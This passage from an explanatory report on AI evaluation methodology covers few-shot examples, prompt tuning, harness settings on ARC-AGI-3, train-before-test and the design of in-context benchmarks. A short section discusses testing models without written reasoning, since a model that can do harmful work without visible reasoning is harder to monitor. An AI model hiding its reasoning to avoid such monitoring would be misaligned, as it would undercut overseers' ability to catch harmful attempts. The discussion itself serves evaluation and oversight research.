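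No single number of examples worked best for every model. One example greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B's score, but using eight erased most of that gain. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did best with none. The small gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains of that size would take at least 700 articles.

The Llama 3.3 70B scores in the table come from a second round of marking. Dwivedi and Soni's first marking program found no valid label in 76% of the model's answers when the prompt had five examples, compared with 19.5% when it had none, so its errors would have made examples look far more harmful than they were. After they replaced the program, only 2% of the five-example answers had no readable label, and F1 rose from 0.256 to 0.785. Going from zero to five examples lowered the model's F1 by about 0.12, and the marking error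 had lowered it by another 0.53.

Their explanation of the error does not fit the code they print. They say the first program missed labels inside longer sentences, and quote an answer that ends with "World". But the printed program searches for a label anywhere in the answer, so it should have found "World". The quoted answer also looks longer than the 20 tokens they allowed. Something clearly went wrong in the marking, but identifying the problem would require the raw answers.

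The design may also explain some of the harm from examples. A prompt with one, two or three examples has to leave out at least one of the four topics. If the models share the bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, they will favour the topics in the examples. Llama 3.3 70B did worst with two examples and partly recovered at five, which is enough to cover every topic. Missing topics can't explain all of the harm, because the model still scored well below its zero-example score when given eight examples.

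Dwivedi and Soni suggest instead that a few examples lead the model to deliberate when it would otherwise just answer. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of 20 tokens. They also used one fixed set of examples for each count, so an unlucky set could explain some of the rises and falls in the score. Repeating the experiment with ten balanced sets per count would help distinguish these explanations.

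### Reasoning models

GPT-4 did better with elaborate prompts that included examples. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) describe Medprompt, a method some of them had developed for medical exams. For each test question, it finds similar solved questions and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. It then asks the question several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer. On MedQA, which has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% with Medprompt.

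OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 96.0% on one benchmark with a simple prompt and no examples. When Nori and colleagues gave it five examples and ran the test three times, its score fell significantly. On their other benchmarks, examples mostly made no difference or lowered the score. Some other kinds of elicitation still helped o1-preview. Taking the most common of several answers improved its score on every benchmark, and describing the task in more detail helped slightly.

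Nori and colleagues suggest that the examples may have confused o1-preview. Another possibility is that the model, at 96%, had very little room to improve. Some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, and they think o1-preview may already have reached the highest score the test allows. Any change to the prompt could then lower the score more easily than raise it. This would explain why the examples didn't help, but not why the score fell significantly.

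*Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) also advises against few-shot prompts for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, saying they have been shown to harm performance on complex tasks. This is second-hand advice in a set of usage guidelines, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. A plausible reason for the advice is that examples that go straight from question to answer look quite unlike what the model learned to produce. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of samples of conversational reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

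But the same model can gain a lot from examples on other tasks. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested it on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was 76.8% with no examples and 91.3% with 30, its best result. GPT-4o needed 40 examples to reach its peak.

Examples can add more when the task is rating reviews than when it is answering medical questions. A medical question with four options already fully specifies the form of the answer, and five other questions probably won't contain the medical fact the model needs. An instruction to rate a review from one to five doesn't specify whether a lukewarm review counts as a three or a four. That depends on the habits of the people who labelled the data, which 30 examples can show the model.

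Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make it less sensitive to the examples it gets. Li and colleagues tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Reordering the examples changed these models' scores by 3.6 and 2.9 points, more than twice as much as for Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes.

### Tests that allow no written reasoning

Some evaluators want to know what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, because a model that can do harmful work this way is harder to monitor. If it has to write out its reasoning to do something harmful, people may be able to read that reasoning and catch the attempt.

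A model told to give only the final answer may still reason first. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview this instruction, and it could still reason in hidden tokens before replying. To rule out reasoning, the evaluator has to use a model with its reasoning switched off and also stop it from explaining itself in the answer. A strict length limit prevents long explanations, but a model that starts with one may be cut off before it answers.

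Examples that give only the answer are one solution, because they show the model that it should answer immediately. Dwivedi and Soni limited responses to 20 tokens and told the models to give only the category name. Llama 3.1 8B did badly with that instruction alone, but a single example raised its F1 by 0.34. The model must already have known a good deal about sorting news articles, since one example could hardly have taught it all four topics.

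In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-locked models, used prompts with ten examples in tests without written reasoning. He also tried repeating the question. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, constrains the model's answers instead.

Examples and repetition need separate measurements, because they probably help in different ways. Write $s(K, r)$ for the score with $K$ examples and $r$ copies of the question. The gains are

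$$\underbrace{s(10, 1) - s(0, 1)}_{\text{from ten examples}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{s(10, 2) - s(10, 1)}_{\text{from repeating the question}}$$

Part of the first gain may come from the model replying in the required format, since a model that starts to explain itself would score badly even on questions it can answer. The second gain is less likely to come from this, because the examples have already shown the model how to reply. Repeating the question may help because the model processes more text before answering and can read the second copy after seeing the whole question.

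Constraining a model to a short answer, without showing it any solved problems, helps show what few-shot examples contribute. If the model scores as well under the constraint as with ten examples, the examples were mainly keeping its answers short. If it scores higher with the examples, they also gave it information about the task.

### Which models and tasks gain from examples?

Base models can gain the most from examples on tasks that call for a written answer, because they may not answer at all without them. Small instruction-tuned models gain when they have the relevant knowledge but don't follow the required format, as Llama 3.1 8B did with news topics. Stronger models, including reasoning models, can gain when the task follows a convention that the instructions leave out, such as where to draw the line between three stars and four.

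Examples are more likely to lower a model's score when it already does well without them. This happened to Llama 3.3 70B with news topics and to o1-preview with medical questions. But Gemini Flash Lite also did well without examples, and adding them didn't lower its score. The risk is greater if the examples leave out some of the possible answers or most of them share the same one.

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026, and several used only one set of examples for each prompt length. With fairly little effort, an evaluator can check whether examples help a new model, and how much the choice of examples changes its score, by running the test once without examples and then with several balanced sets in random orders. If the model does clearly better without examples, a few-shot score on its own will understate what it can do.

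## What happens when fixed and tuned elicitation are compared on the same test?

Suppose model A scores 64% on a test with a fixed prompt and model B scores 58%. An evaluator then tunes the prompt for each model separately, which raises A to 70% and B to 74%. A led by six points and now trails by four. With $e_0$ for the fixed prompt and $g$ for the elicitation gap, B overtakes A whenever

$$g(B, e_0) - g(A, e_0) > s(A, e_0) - s(B, e_0)$$

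Here the gaps are 16 and 6 points, and the difference of 10 is larger than A's lead. For a ranking to hold, the gaps must differ by less than the lead. A fixed prompt is therefore more reliable for ranking models that are 30 points apart than models that are 3 points apart. Evaluators can measure how much the gaps differ in practice by running the same models on the same test with both fixed and tuned elicitation.

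### An automatic prompt search inside HELM

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, added automatic prompt tuning to HELM, Stanford's fixed-prompt test suite. They used DSPy, a programming framework that treats a prompt as a template with slots for an instruction and some worked examples. A program called an optimiser fills the slots. Let $\Phi_p(x)$ be the model's answer to question $x$ under prompt $p$, and let $\mu$ be the marking rule. The optimiser looks for the prompt with the highest average mark on a validation set $V$ of labelled questions:

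$$p^* = \arg\max_p \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{(x,y) \in V} \mu(\Phi_p(x), y)$$

Aali and colleagues tried two optimisers. BFRS runs the model on training questions and keeps the answers that the marking rule accepts, so the model writes its own worked examples. It then draws sets of up to three examples at random, tries 16 prompts on the validation set and returns the best. MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions, based on a summary of the data and the results of earlier trials. After each of its 13 trials, it updates a statistical estimate of which instructions and examples work well together, and uses it to choose the next combination. Neither optimiser had access to HELM's test questions.

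Every model got the same number of trials, so none had the benefit of extra effort.

For comparison, Aali and colleagues ran three prompts with no search and no worked examples. The first was HELM's zero-shot prompt, the second put the same instruction in DSPy's layout, and the third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent.

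| Model | HELM's prompt | DSPy layout | Chain of thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

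Each model's best prompt scored an average of 6 points higher than HELM's prompt. Aali and colleagues picked the best prompt by its test score, which introduces the selection bias that a separate test set is meant to prevent. The bias is small here, because chain of thought alone, with no selection, raised the average from 60.5% to 66.2%. Selection can therefore account for only about half a point of the gain.

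Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for reasoning. Once the prompt did that, the optimisers raised the average only from 66.2% to 66.3%. The chain-of-thought prompt used 164 more tokens per question than HELM's, while the optimisers BFRS and MIPROv2 added more than 1,700, mostly for worked examples. Aali and colleagues conclude that chain of thought gives the most improvement for the tokens it adds. Their comparison counts only prompt tokens and leaves out the longer answers that reasoning produces. They limited answers to fewer than 200 tokens, so the omission can't be large, but the limit may have cut some reasoning short.

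The result needs a fresh test before it is applied to newer models. Only o3-mini was a reasoning model, and it gained the least (2.3 points). It had its best average with the plain instruction in DSPy's layout, which did not ask for reasoning. On GPQA, switching to that layout raised o3-mini from 57.6% to 66.6% and Llama from 40.4% to 55.8%, but lowered GPT-4o from 45.5% to 41.7%.

Searching for a prompt can also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, MIPROv2 chose a prompt that scored 56.5% with Llama, compared with 64.7% for HELM's prompt and 68.5% for plain chain of thought. MMLU-Pro had only 35 validation questions. At 65% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 8 points, so the validation scores could hardly separate good prompts from mediocre ones.

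### How far the rankings moved

When Aali and colleagues gave each of the six models its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and first place changed on two.

| Benchmark | With HELM's prompt | With each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini 77.1, Claude 76.3 | Claude 80.6, o3-mini 78.4 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3-mini 34.0, Claude 21.0 | Claude 35.3, o3-mini 34.7 |
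| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 84.0, GPT-4o 81.1 | GPT-4o 90.7, Gemini 84.2 |

The new order is clear only on GSM8K, because the other two new leads are smaller than the margins of error, which are two to three points on each score. On MedCalc-Bench, the new order matters less than the loss of o3-mini's 13-point lead over Claude. Tuning added 14.3 points to Claude's score and 0.7 to o3-mini's, so HELM's prompt had understated the two models' scores by very different amounts. On GPQA, tuning widened the gap between the same two models from 0.6 points to 4.3.

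All three reversals already appear in the chain-of-thought column, where every model had the same fixed prompt, so they are not evidence for tuning each model separately. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, Claude scored 79.7% with that prompt and o3-mini scored 76.2%. The study mostly shows that HELM's prompt suited o3-mini, which reasons without being asked, better than it suited models that need to be told to reason. A better fixed prompt removed most of that disadvantage, with a small fraction of the compute that a prompt search needs.

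That may not hold on other tests. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) collects earlier findings on how prompts and models interact. In one, neutral changes of format moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. In another, researchers ranked prompts by how well they worked with each model, and the rankings for different models agreed only weakly (0.238 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). If that is typical, no single prompt can be best for every model, though one can still be good enough for all of them.

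In one comparison, Aali and colleagues repeat the mistake of the Gemini launch. With a prompt tuned by MIPROv2, Qwen3 4B scored 78.8% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, up from 65.4% with a plain prompt. They compare this with GPT-4o's 81.7% on HELM's public leaderboard, which was measured without a tuned prompt. Tuning did help Qwen, but the gap could be much wider if someone tuned GPT-4o's prompt as well.

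### Asking for short answers

A prompt can also favour models of a certain size. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 31 models the same bare prompts on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion weights did better on average than models with 70 billion or more. Hakim suspected that long responses were leading the large models away from correct answers, and reran seven models on those 115 problems, asking for a solution in under 50 words for mathematics and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice.

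The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The table shows the small models' lead in points, and negative numbers mean the large models led.

| Benchmark | Problems | Usual prompt | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
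| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| All five | 115 | 44.2 | 14.8 |

The large models led on two benchmarks, which together supplied 24 problems, but the small models still led over all 115. When Hakim asked for the answer alone, the large models scored 61.7%, so a little reasoning seems to have helped them. This fits the HELM study, where the chains of thought that raised scores were also short.

I would not put much weight on the reversal, because Hakim chose the problems for the large models' failures on them. If two equally good prompts each have an 80% chance of getting any given problem right, independently of each other, the first will fail on about 20 problems out of 100. An evaluator who retests only those 20 with the second prompt will get about 16 right, so the second prompt will look much better than the first. Real prompts tend to fail on the same problems, which makes this effect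 smaller, but it probably still accounts for some of the 26-point rise. Hakim could have measured how much by testing a neutral rewording on the same 115 problems, or by running the brief prompt on the other 1,370, where brevity may have done harm.

The small models' results give Hakim some support. They had been selected for doing well, so the same effect should have lowered their scores, but the scores fell only slightly.

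The brief prompts also changed the form of the answer. The usual multiple-choice prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one told the model to reply with a letter, which is what the marking program searched for. Hakim checked 200 answers by hand and found the program had read 98.5% correctly, but a sample of the large models' failures would have been more informative. One of the four large models in the retest was DeepSeek 67B, which Hakim lists as a base model, so an explicit instruction might help it for reasons unrelated to brevity.

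The paper also describes its models inconsistently. The text says Hakim compared 10 small models with 11 large ones, but the list has 19 models with up to 10 billion weights and only 4 with 70 billion or more. Two of the four "large" models in the retest have fewer than 70 billion weights. The experiment gives a reason to try a brief prompt on large models, but it doesn't establish that small models' leads on standard benchmarks come from the prompt.

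### One model and two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day. The scores depend on how few actions the model needs compared with people, so 62.7% isn't the share of games Astra solved.

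The harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and, when a conversation gets long, replaces older material with a shorter version, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at each of Astra's reasoning settings.

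| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses used the same setting, the difference was 36 points at "max" and 80 points at "low". Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but hardly affected them with the adapter. On the runs in which Astra solved a game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out each game repeatedly.

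OpenAI had called for a change of this kind in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its models are trained with them and ChatGPT uses them.

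François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

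ARC Prize now treats the Standard harness as a way to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the adapter as a measure of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It still believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI on either score. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, agrees on that point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He finds the result impressive and says that the main unknown is how robustly Astra can build models of unfamiliar games.

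Some news coverage compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

TNW's headline goes too far the other way. The adapter gives Astra a memory but, unlike the dictionary in Greenblatt and colleagues' translation example, no information about the task. Astra still has to discover the games' rules and plan its moves, so the 99.9% is good evidence that it can do what these games require. A harness hand-crafted for a single game, like the one in Lambert's example, leaves more doubt about whether the model or the harness's designers solved the game. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG,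 where it could write and run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote its own programs to find routes and predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no code interpreter.

The Standard score measures how well a model decides what to write down when its notes are all it will have. This matters to someone who wants to read everything a model carries from one step to the next, because the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

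Neither score is ideal for ranking models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says Claude Opus 5 completed every level with it and scored 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a developer's claim about its own product, so it deserves less trust than ARC Prize's runs. If it is right, most of Astra's 32-point lead over Opus 5 in the Standard harness came from Opus 5's larger elicitation gap. But two models that score nearly 100% could still differ in ways these games are too easy to reveal.

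### Training every model before the test

Another approach is to give every model the same practice. A fixed few-shot prompt supplies every model with the same examples, but it can't undo the advantage of a model that has seen thousands of similar questions in training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt took up this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). The "test task" here means questions of the same type as the benchmark's, not the benchmark's own questions and answers, so a model can be well practised without anyone having cheated. Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it. If $T_D(M)$ is model $M$ after training on data $D$, the evaluator compares

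$$s(T_D(M_1), e_0) \quad \text{with} \quad s(T_D(M_2), e_0)$$

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt developed the idea in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). Wang and Heckel report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) that this work showed models' rankings often differ between related benchmarks but agree much better after the training. The apparent gains of newer models over older ones also disappeared.

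Suitable training data is hard to find. MMLU's validation set, for example, consists largely of reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Many mathematics competitions used as benchmarks have no training set at all. Training every model on the same data avoids the choice of prompt, but the evaluator must still choose the data, and that choice also affects the result. When Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by over 16 points.

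Wang and Heckel's own method, published in March 2026, does without a training set. It needs one question with its answer, and the test questions without theirs. In the first stage, the model attempts the solved question many times and reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts, which teaches it the format. In the second, the model gives 32 answers $a_1, \ldots, a_{32}$ to each test question. Nobody tells it which are right. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and each attempt earns the reward

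$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Some tests require both stages. When Wang and Heckel used only the second stage on a benchmark of hospital cases, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its answers therefore agreed almost perfectly, which earned it the reward, but its accuracy was 25%.

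With both stages, the correlation between models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On the hospital cases, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B, which is specialised for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen models were about as accurate as human doctors, though in a simplified version of the test that supplies all the findings at once.

In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning beat the base model by 27 points on average. The difference almost vanished when Wang and Heckel applied their method. A Llama base model with 3 billion weights rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on one test, which cut its fine-tuned version's lead from 49.4 points to 5.8. Models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, however, kept their advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported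 gains in reasoning were actually gains in familiarity with the task.

Some caution is needed with those figures, because the "before" scores come from other researchers' papers and the "after" scores come from Wang and Heckel's runs. The fine-tuned Llama model's score fell from a reported 50.0% to 46.3%, which suggests the conditions differed.

The model trains on the test questions but never sees their answers. Wang and Heckel also trained models on 250 questions and tested them on 250 others. Accuracy on the two halves was almost equal, so the models were not just memorising.

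The second stage reinforces whichever answer a model gives most often. Suppose 12 of a model's 32 answers to a question are correct and the other 20 are all different from one another. A test that averages over the answers gives it 0.375. Since the correct answer is the most common, training can raise the score to nearly 1. If a wrong answer had been the most common, training would have pushed the score towards 0. The final score is thus probably close to what the model would have got by majority vote before training. Seen this way, the base model could already give the correct answers, but not reliably, and part of what the earlier fine-tuning did was make it reliable. A researcher studying what training adds to a model may well not count that as a gain in capability, but someone who has to rely on a single answer would.

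For a very small model on GSM8K, ordinary testing took 19 minutes, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long, and conventional fine-tuning before the test took 32 times as long. Their method doesn't suit programming tasks, because correct programs can vary so much that a majority vote over them means little. Wang and Heckel have not yet extended it to agents.

It also requires control over a model's weights, which the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release. A developer could train its own model this way and publish the score, but outsiders would have to trust that every company had used the same method. For closed models, the nearest substitute is an automatic prompt search with the same number of trials for each model, because it only requires sending prompts and marking the answers. In the HELM study, even the most expensive search cost less than $10.

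## How is a benchmark built around in-context examples?

In an in-context benchmark, the model has to work out the task or the method from the examples, so an evaluator can't remove them and still have a sensible question, as they could on a test such as MMLU. The designer has to decide what information the examples must contain, how many to give, how closely they should resemble the test item and how long the prompt can be. CME-SpectrumBench, the physics benchmark with the four grids of data, shows how much these decisions depend on one another.

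### Questions from a simulator

Physicists who measure a spectrum want to recover the behaviour of the electrons behind it, which is hard. The reverse calculation is easy. If electrons with momentum $k$ have energy $\epsilon(k)$, and $\Sigma''$ is the width of the bright line they leave in the data, the intensity at energy $\omega$ is

$$A(k,\omega) = \frac{\Sigma''}{(\omega-\epsilon(k))^2 + (\Sigma'')^2}$$

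Wong and colleagues wrote a simulator that starts from a known curve $\epsilon(k)$, computes the spectrum, blurs it slightly as a real instrument would, and adds noise. The model is given only the resulting spectrum and has to recover the curve. Since the evaluators chose the curve, they know the right answer exactly, which they would not with laboratory data.

The benchmark has 38 types of question, each at five levels of noise or blurring, for a total of 190 questions. In 15 types the model reads off a single value, such as the Fermi energy. In 16 it traces a whole curve and returns a list of numbers. In the other seven it gives a value that depends on a curve, such as the slope at one end. In most types the noise rises to 40% of the strongest signal. The true answers stay the same at every level, so any fall in the score comes from the noise or blurring.

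The written instructions define the quantity, warn that the data may be noisy or blurred, and state how many numbers to return. The model has to work out the method from the solved spectra.

### Marking near misses

Wong and colleagues set the tolerance $\gamma$ in their scoring formula close to the usual experimental uncertainty, 0.003 electron-volts for energies. They chose this formula over a bell curve because its score falls more slowly as the error grows. The table compares the formula with a bell curve that also gives 0.5 at an error of 0.003.

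| Error (electron-volts) | Score under the benchmark's rule | Score under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0 |

The rule gives some credit for near misses but almost none for guessing. A random guess within a range 0.5 electron-volts wide would score about 0.02 on average ($\pi\gamma/0.5$).

An average of partial-credit scores is harder to interpret than a percentage of correct answers. The best model's 0.34 under direct prompting could mean that it was off by about 0.004 electron-volts every time, or that it was exactly right on a third of the questions and far off on the rest. A physicist could use the model for rough work in the first case, but could not trust any single answer in the second. Publishing the distribution of errors would show which case is closer to the truth.

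The best model with code tools scored 0.46 and the graduate student's program scored 0.45, but the leaderboard has no error bars, so this difference means little. The program's score is also somewhat too high. The program often had several ways of fitting a curve, and Wong and colleagues ran them all and kept whichever scored best on each question. Nobody analysing a real spectrum could do that, because it requires knowing the answer. However, Wong and colleagues say that professional analysis is well above the program's standard, because experts check each fit and throw out bad data.

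### Did the models take shortcuts?

Finding the slope of a curve rigorously requires tracing the curve first, so questions about slopes and other derived values should be at least as hard as questions about curves. Yet models often scored higher on the derived values. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models skipped the proper analysis and used a rougher rule.

The scoring can produce the same pattern even when the model takes no shortcut. Suppose a model traces a curve with the right shape but places every point 0.006 electron-volts too high. Each point scores 0.2, so the curve scores 0.2. The slope is still exactly right, so it scores 1. Random errors at individual points also partly cancel when the model combines the points into one number.

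Long lists are also a problem because the benchmark discards any answer with the wrong number of values. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that single values may be easier to return. Running code improved scores most for curves, which fits that explanation. A better check for shortcuts would be to ask for the curve and its slope in the same answer and see whether the two match.

On one type of curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did badly with clean data and better with 10% noise. At 40% noise, its answers resembled a random walk. The researchers suggest that a little noise pushed the model away from a bad rule, but with one model and one type of question, ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result.

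### What the examples have to settle

The physics prompts name the quantity to be found, and a model trained on physics textbooks has already learned what a Fermi energy is. In ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver has to work out an unstated rule from the examples alone. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require basic ideas such as counting, shape and the persistence of objects, but no language or specialist knowledge.

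When the rule appears nowhere else, the designer has to make sure the examples are enough to determine the answer. Let $H$ be the set of rules that a sensible solver might consider, and let $H_n$ be those that fit all $n$ examples:

$$H_n = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n\}$$

A test item is fair if every rule left in $H_n$ gives the same answer for it. Suppose the examples are (2, 5) → 5 and (1, 8) → 8. "Take the larger number" and "take the second number" both fit. The test item (3, 9) is fair because both rules give 9, but (7, 3) is not, because the first rule gives 7 and the second gives 3. Adding the example (6, 4) → 6 would rule out "take the second number" and make (7, 3) fair.

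Rules with rare exceptions need many more examples. If an exception affects 1% of inputs, three random examples will all miss it 97% of the time, and 300 will all miss it about 5% of the time. To use only a few examples, a designer has to choose them by hand so that at least one shows the exception.

Nobody can write down $H$ for a puzzle about coloured shapes, so designers test people instead. For the benchmark's second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two had solved. If people with no training independently reach the same grid, the examples probably determine the answer well enough. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that solvers took 2.7 minutes on average, but the later paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about five minutes for the same benchmark.

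The right answer still doesn't prove that the solver reasoned as the designer intended. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry scored 20%, but 49% of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one team. Most of the successful programs searched through huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted the examples. To make such searches harder, Chollet and colleagues designed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to combine several rules. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. With 100 basic operations to choose from, a search has 100 candidates for a one-step rule and 100 million for a four-step rule.

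The change had a large effect at first. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues regard as noise. A preview version of o3 had reached 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. In 2026, ARC Prize verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, so ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models.

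At the other extreme, *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on nine kinds of question about images, such as counting objects or saying which of two captions is correct. The model chooses from two to four options after seeing zero, four or eight solved examples. The question already makes the task clear, so the examples do little to clarify it.

Examples did little for the instruction-tuned models and sometimes lowered their scores. Base models gained more, in some cases over ten points. The results show that a benchmark can include examples in every prompt and still mostly measure what a model can do without them. All 26 models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current models use image examples.

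### How many examples?

The physics grids are so large that Wong and colleagues could not vary the number of examples without also changing the length of the prompt or the resolution of the data.

Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) used short examples in *MIR-Bench*, so they could vary the number per prompt from four to 2,048. Each example shows the input and output of a hidden function, which the model has to apply to a new input. They took the functions from introductory programming exercises and had GPT-4o write programs that generate inputs. On the 300 functions where they expected many examples to help most, GPT-4o's accuracy was 51.8% with 16 examples, 56.7% with 64 and with 256, and 55.2% with 1,024.

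To find out why the gains stop, Yan and colleagues also lengthened prompts without adding information. They took 16 examples and repeated either one or all of them until the prompt was as long as one with hundreds of different examples. The five models tested generally did better with new examples than with repeated ones, so most of them combined information from many examples. The advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. They conclude that the models could find the useful examples but became distracted when they had to combine too many.

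The same method would work for the physics benchmark. An evaluator could compare a prompt containing three different solved spectra with one containing the same solved spectrum three times. Both prompts contain four grids at full resolution, so a difference in score would come mainly from the extra information in the other two examples. The comparison would show whether the second and third examples have any effect, but not what a tenth would add.

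### How close should the examples be to the test item?

An example that is too similar to the test item can give away the answer. Wong and colleagues guard against copying by making sure that no test answer matches an example's answer. This works well when the answer is a single energy. If the three example answers are 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 and the true answer is 5.40, a model that copies one of them scores almost zero.

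Curves are harder to protect from copying, because a model that copies an example's curve will earn marks wherever that curve crosses the true one. In a two-way classification task, matches are unavoidable, since any set of examples that covers both labels contains the right answer. In these cases, the designer can measure how much copying would earn by using a simple program that finds the example whose input is most like the test input and returns its answer. If the program scores 40%, a model's score of 45% is very little evidence that it can do more than copy.

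Yan and colleagues made copying the examples less useful by asking for slightly harder test inputs, with larger numbers or longer lists. ARC-AGI-2 compared its puzzles with one another and removed any pair that a single program would probably solve, so learning to solve one puzzle should help a system little with the others.

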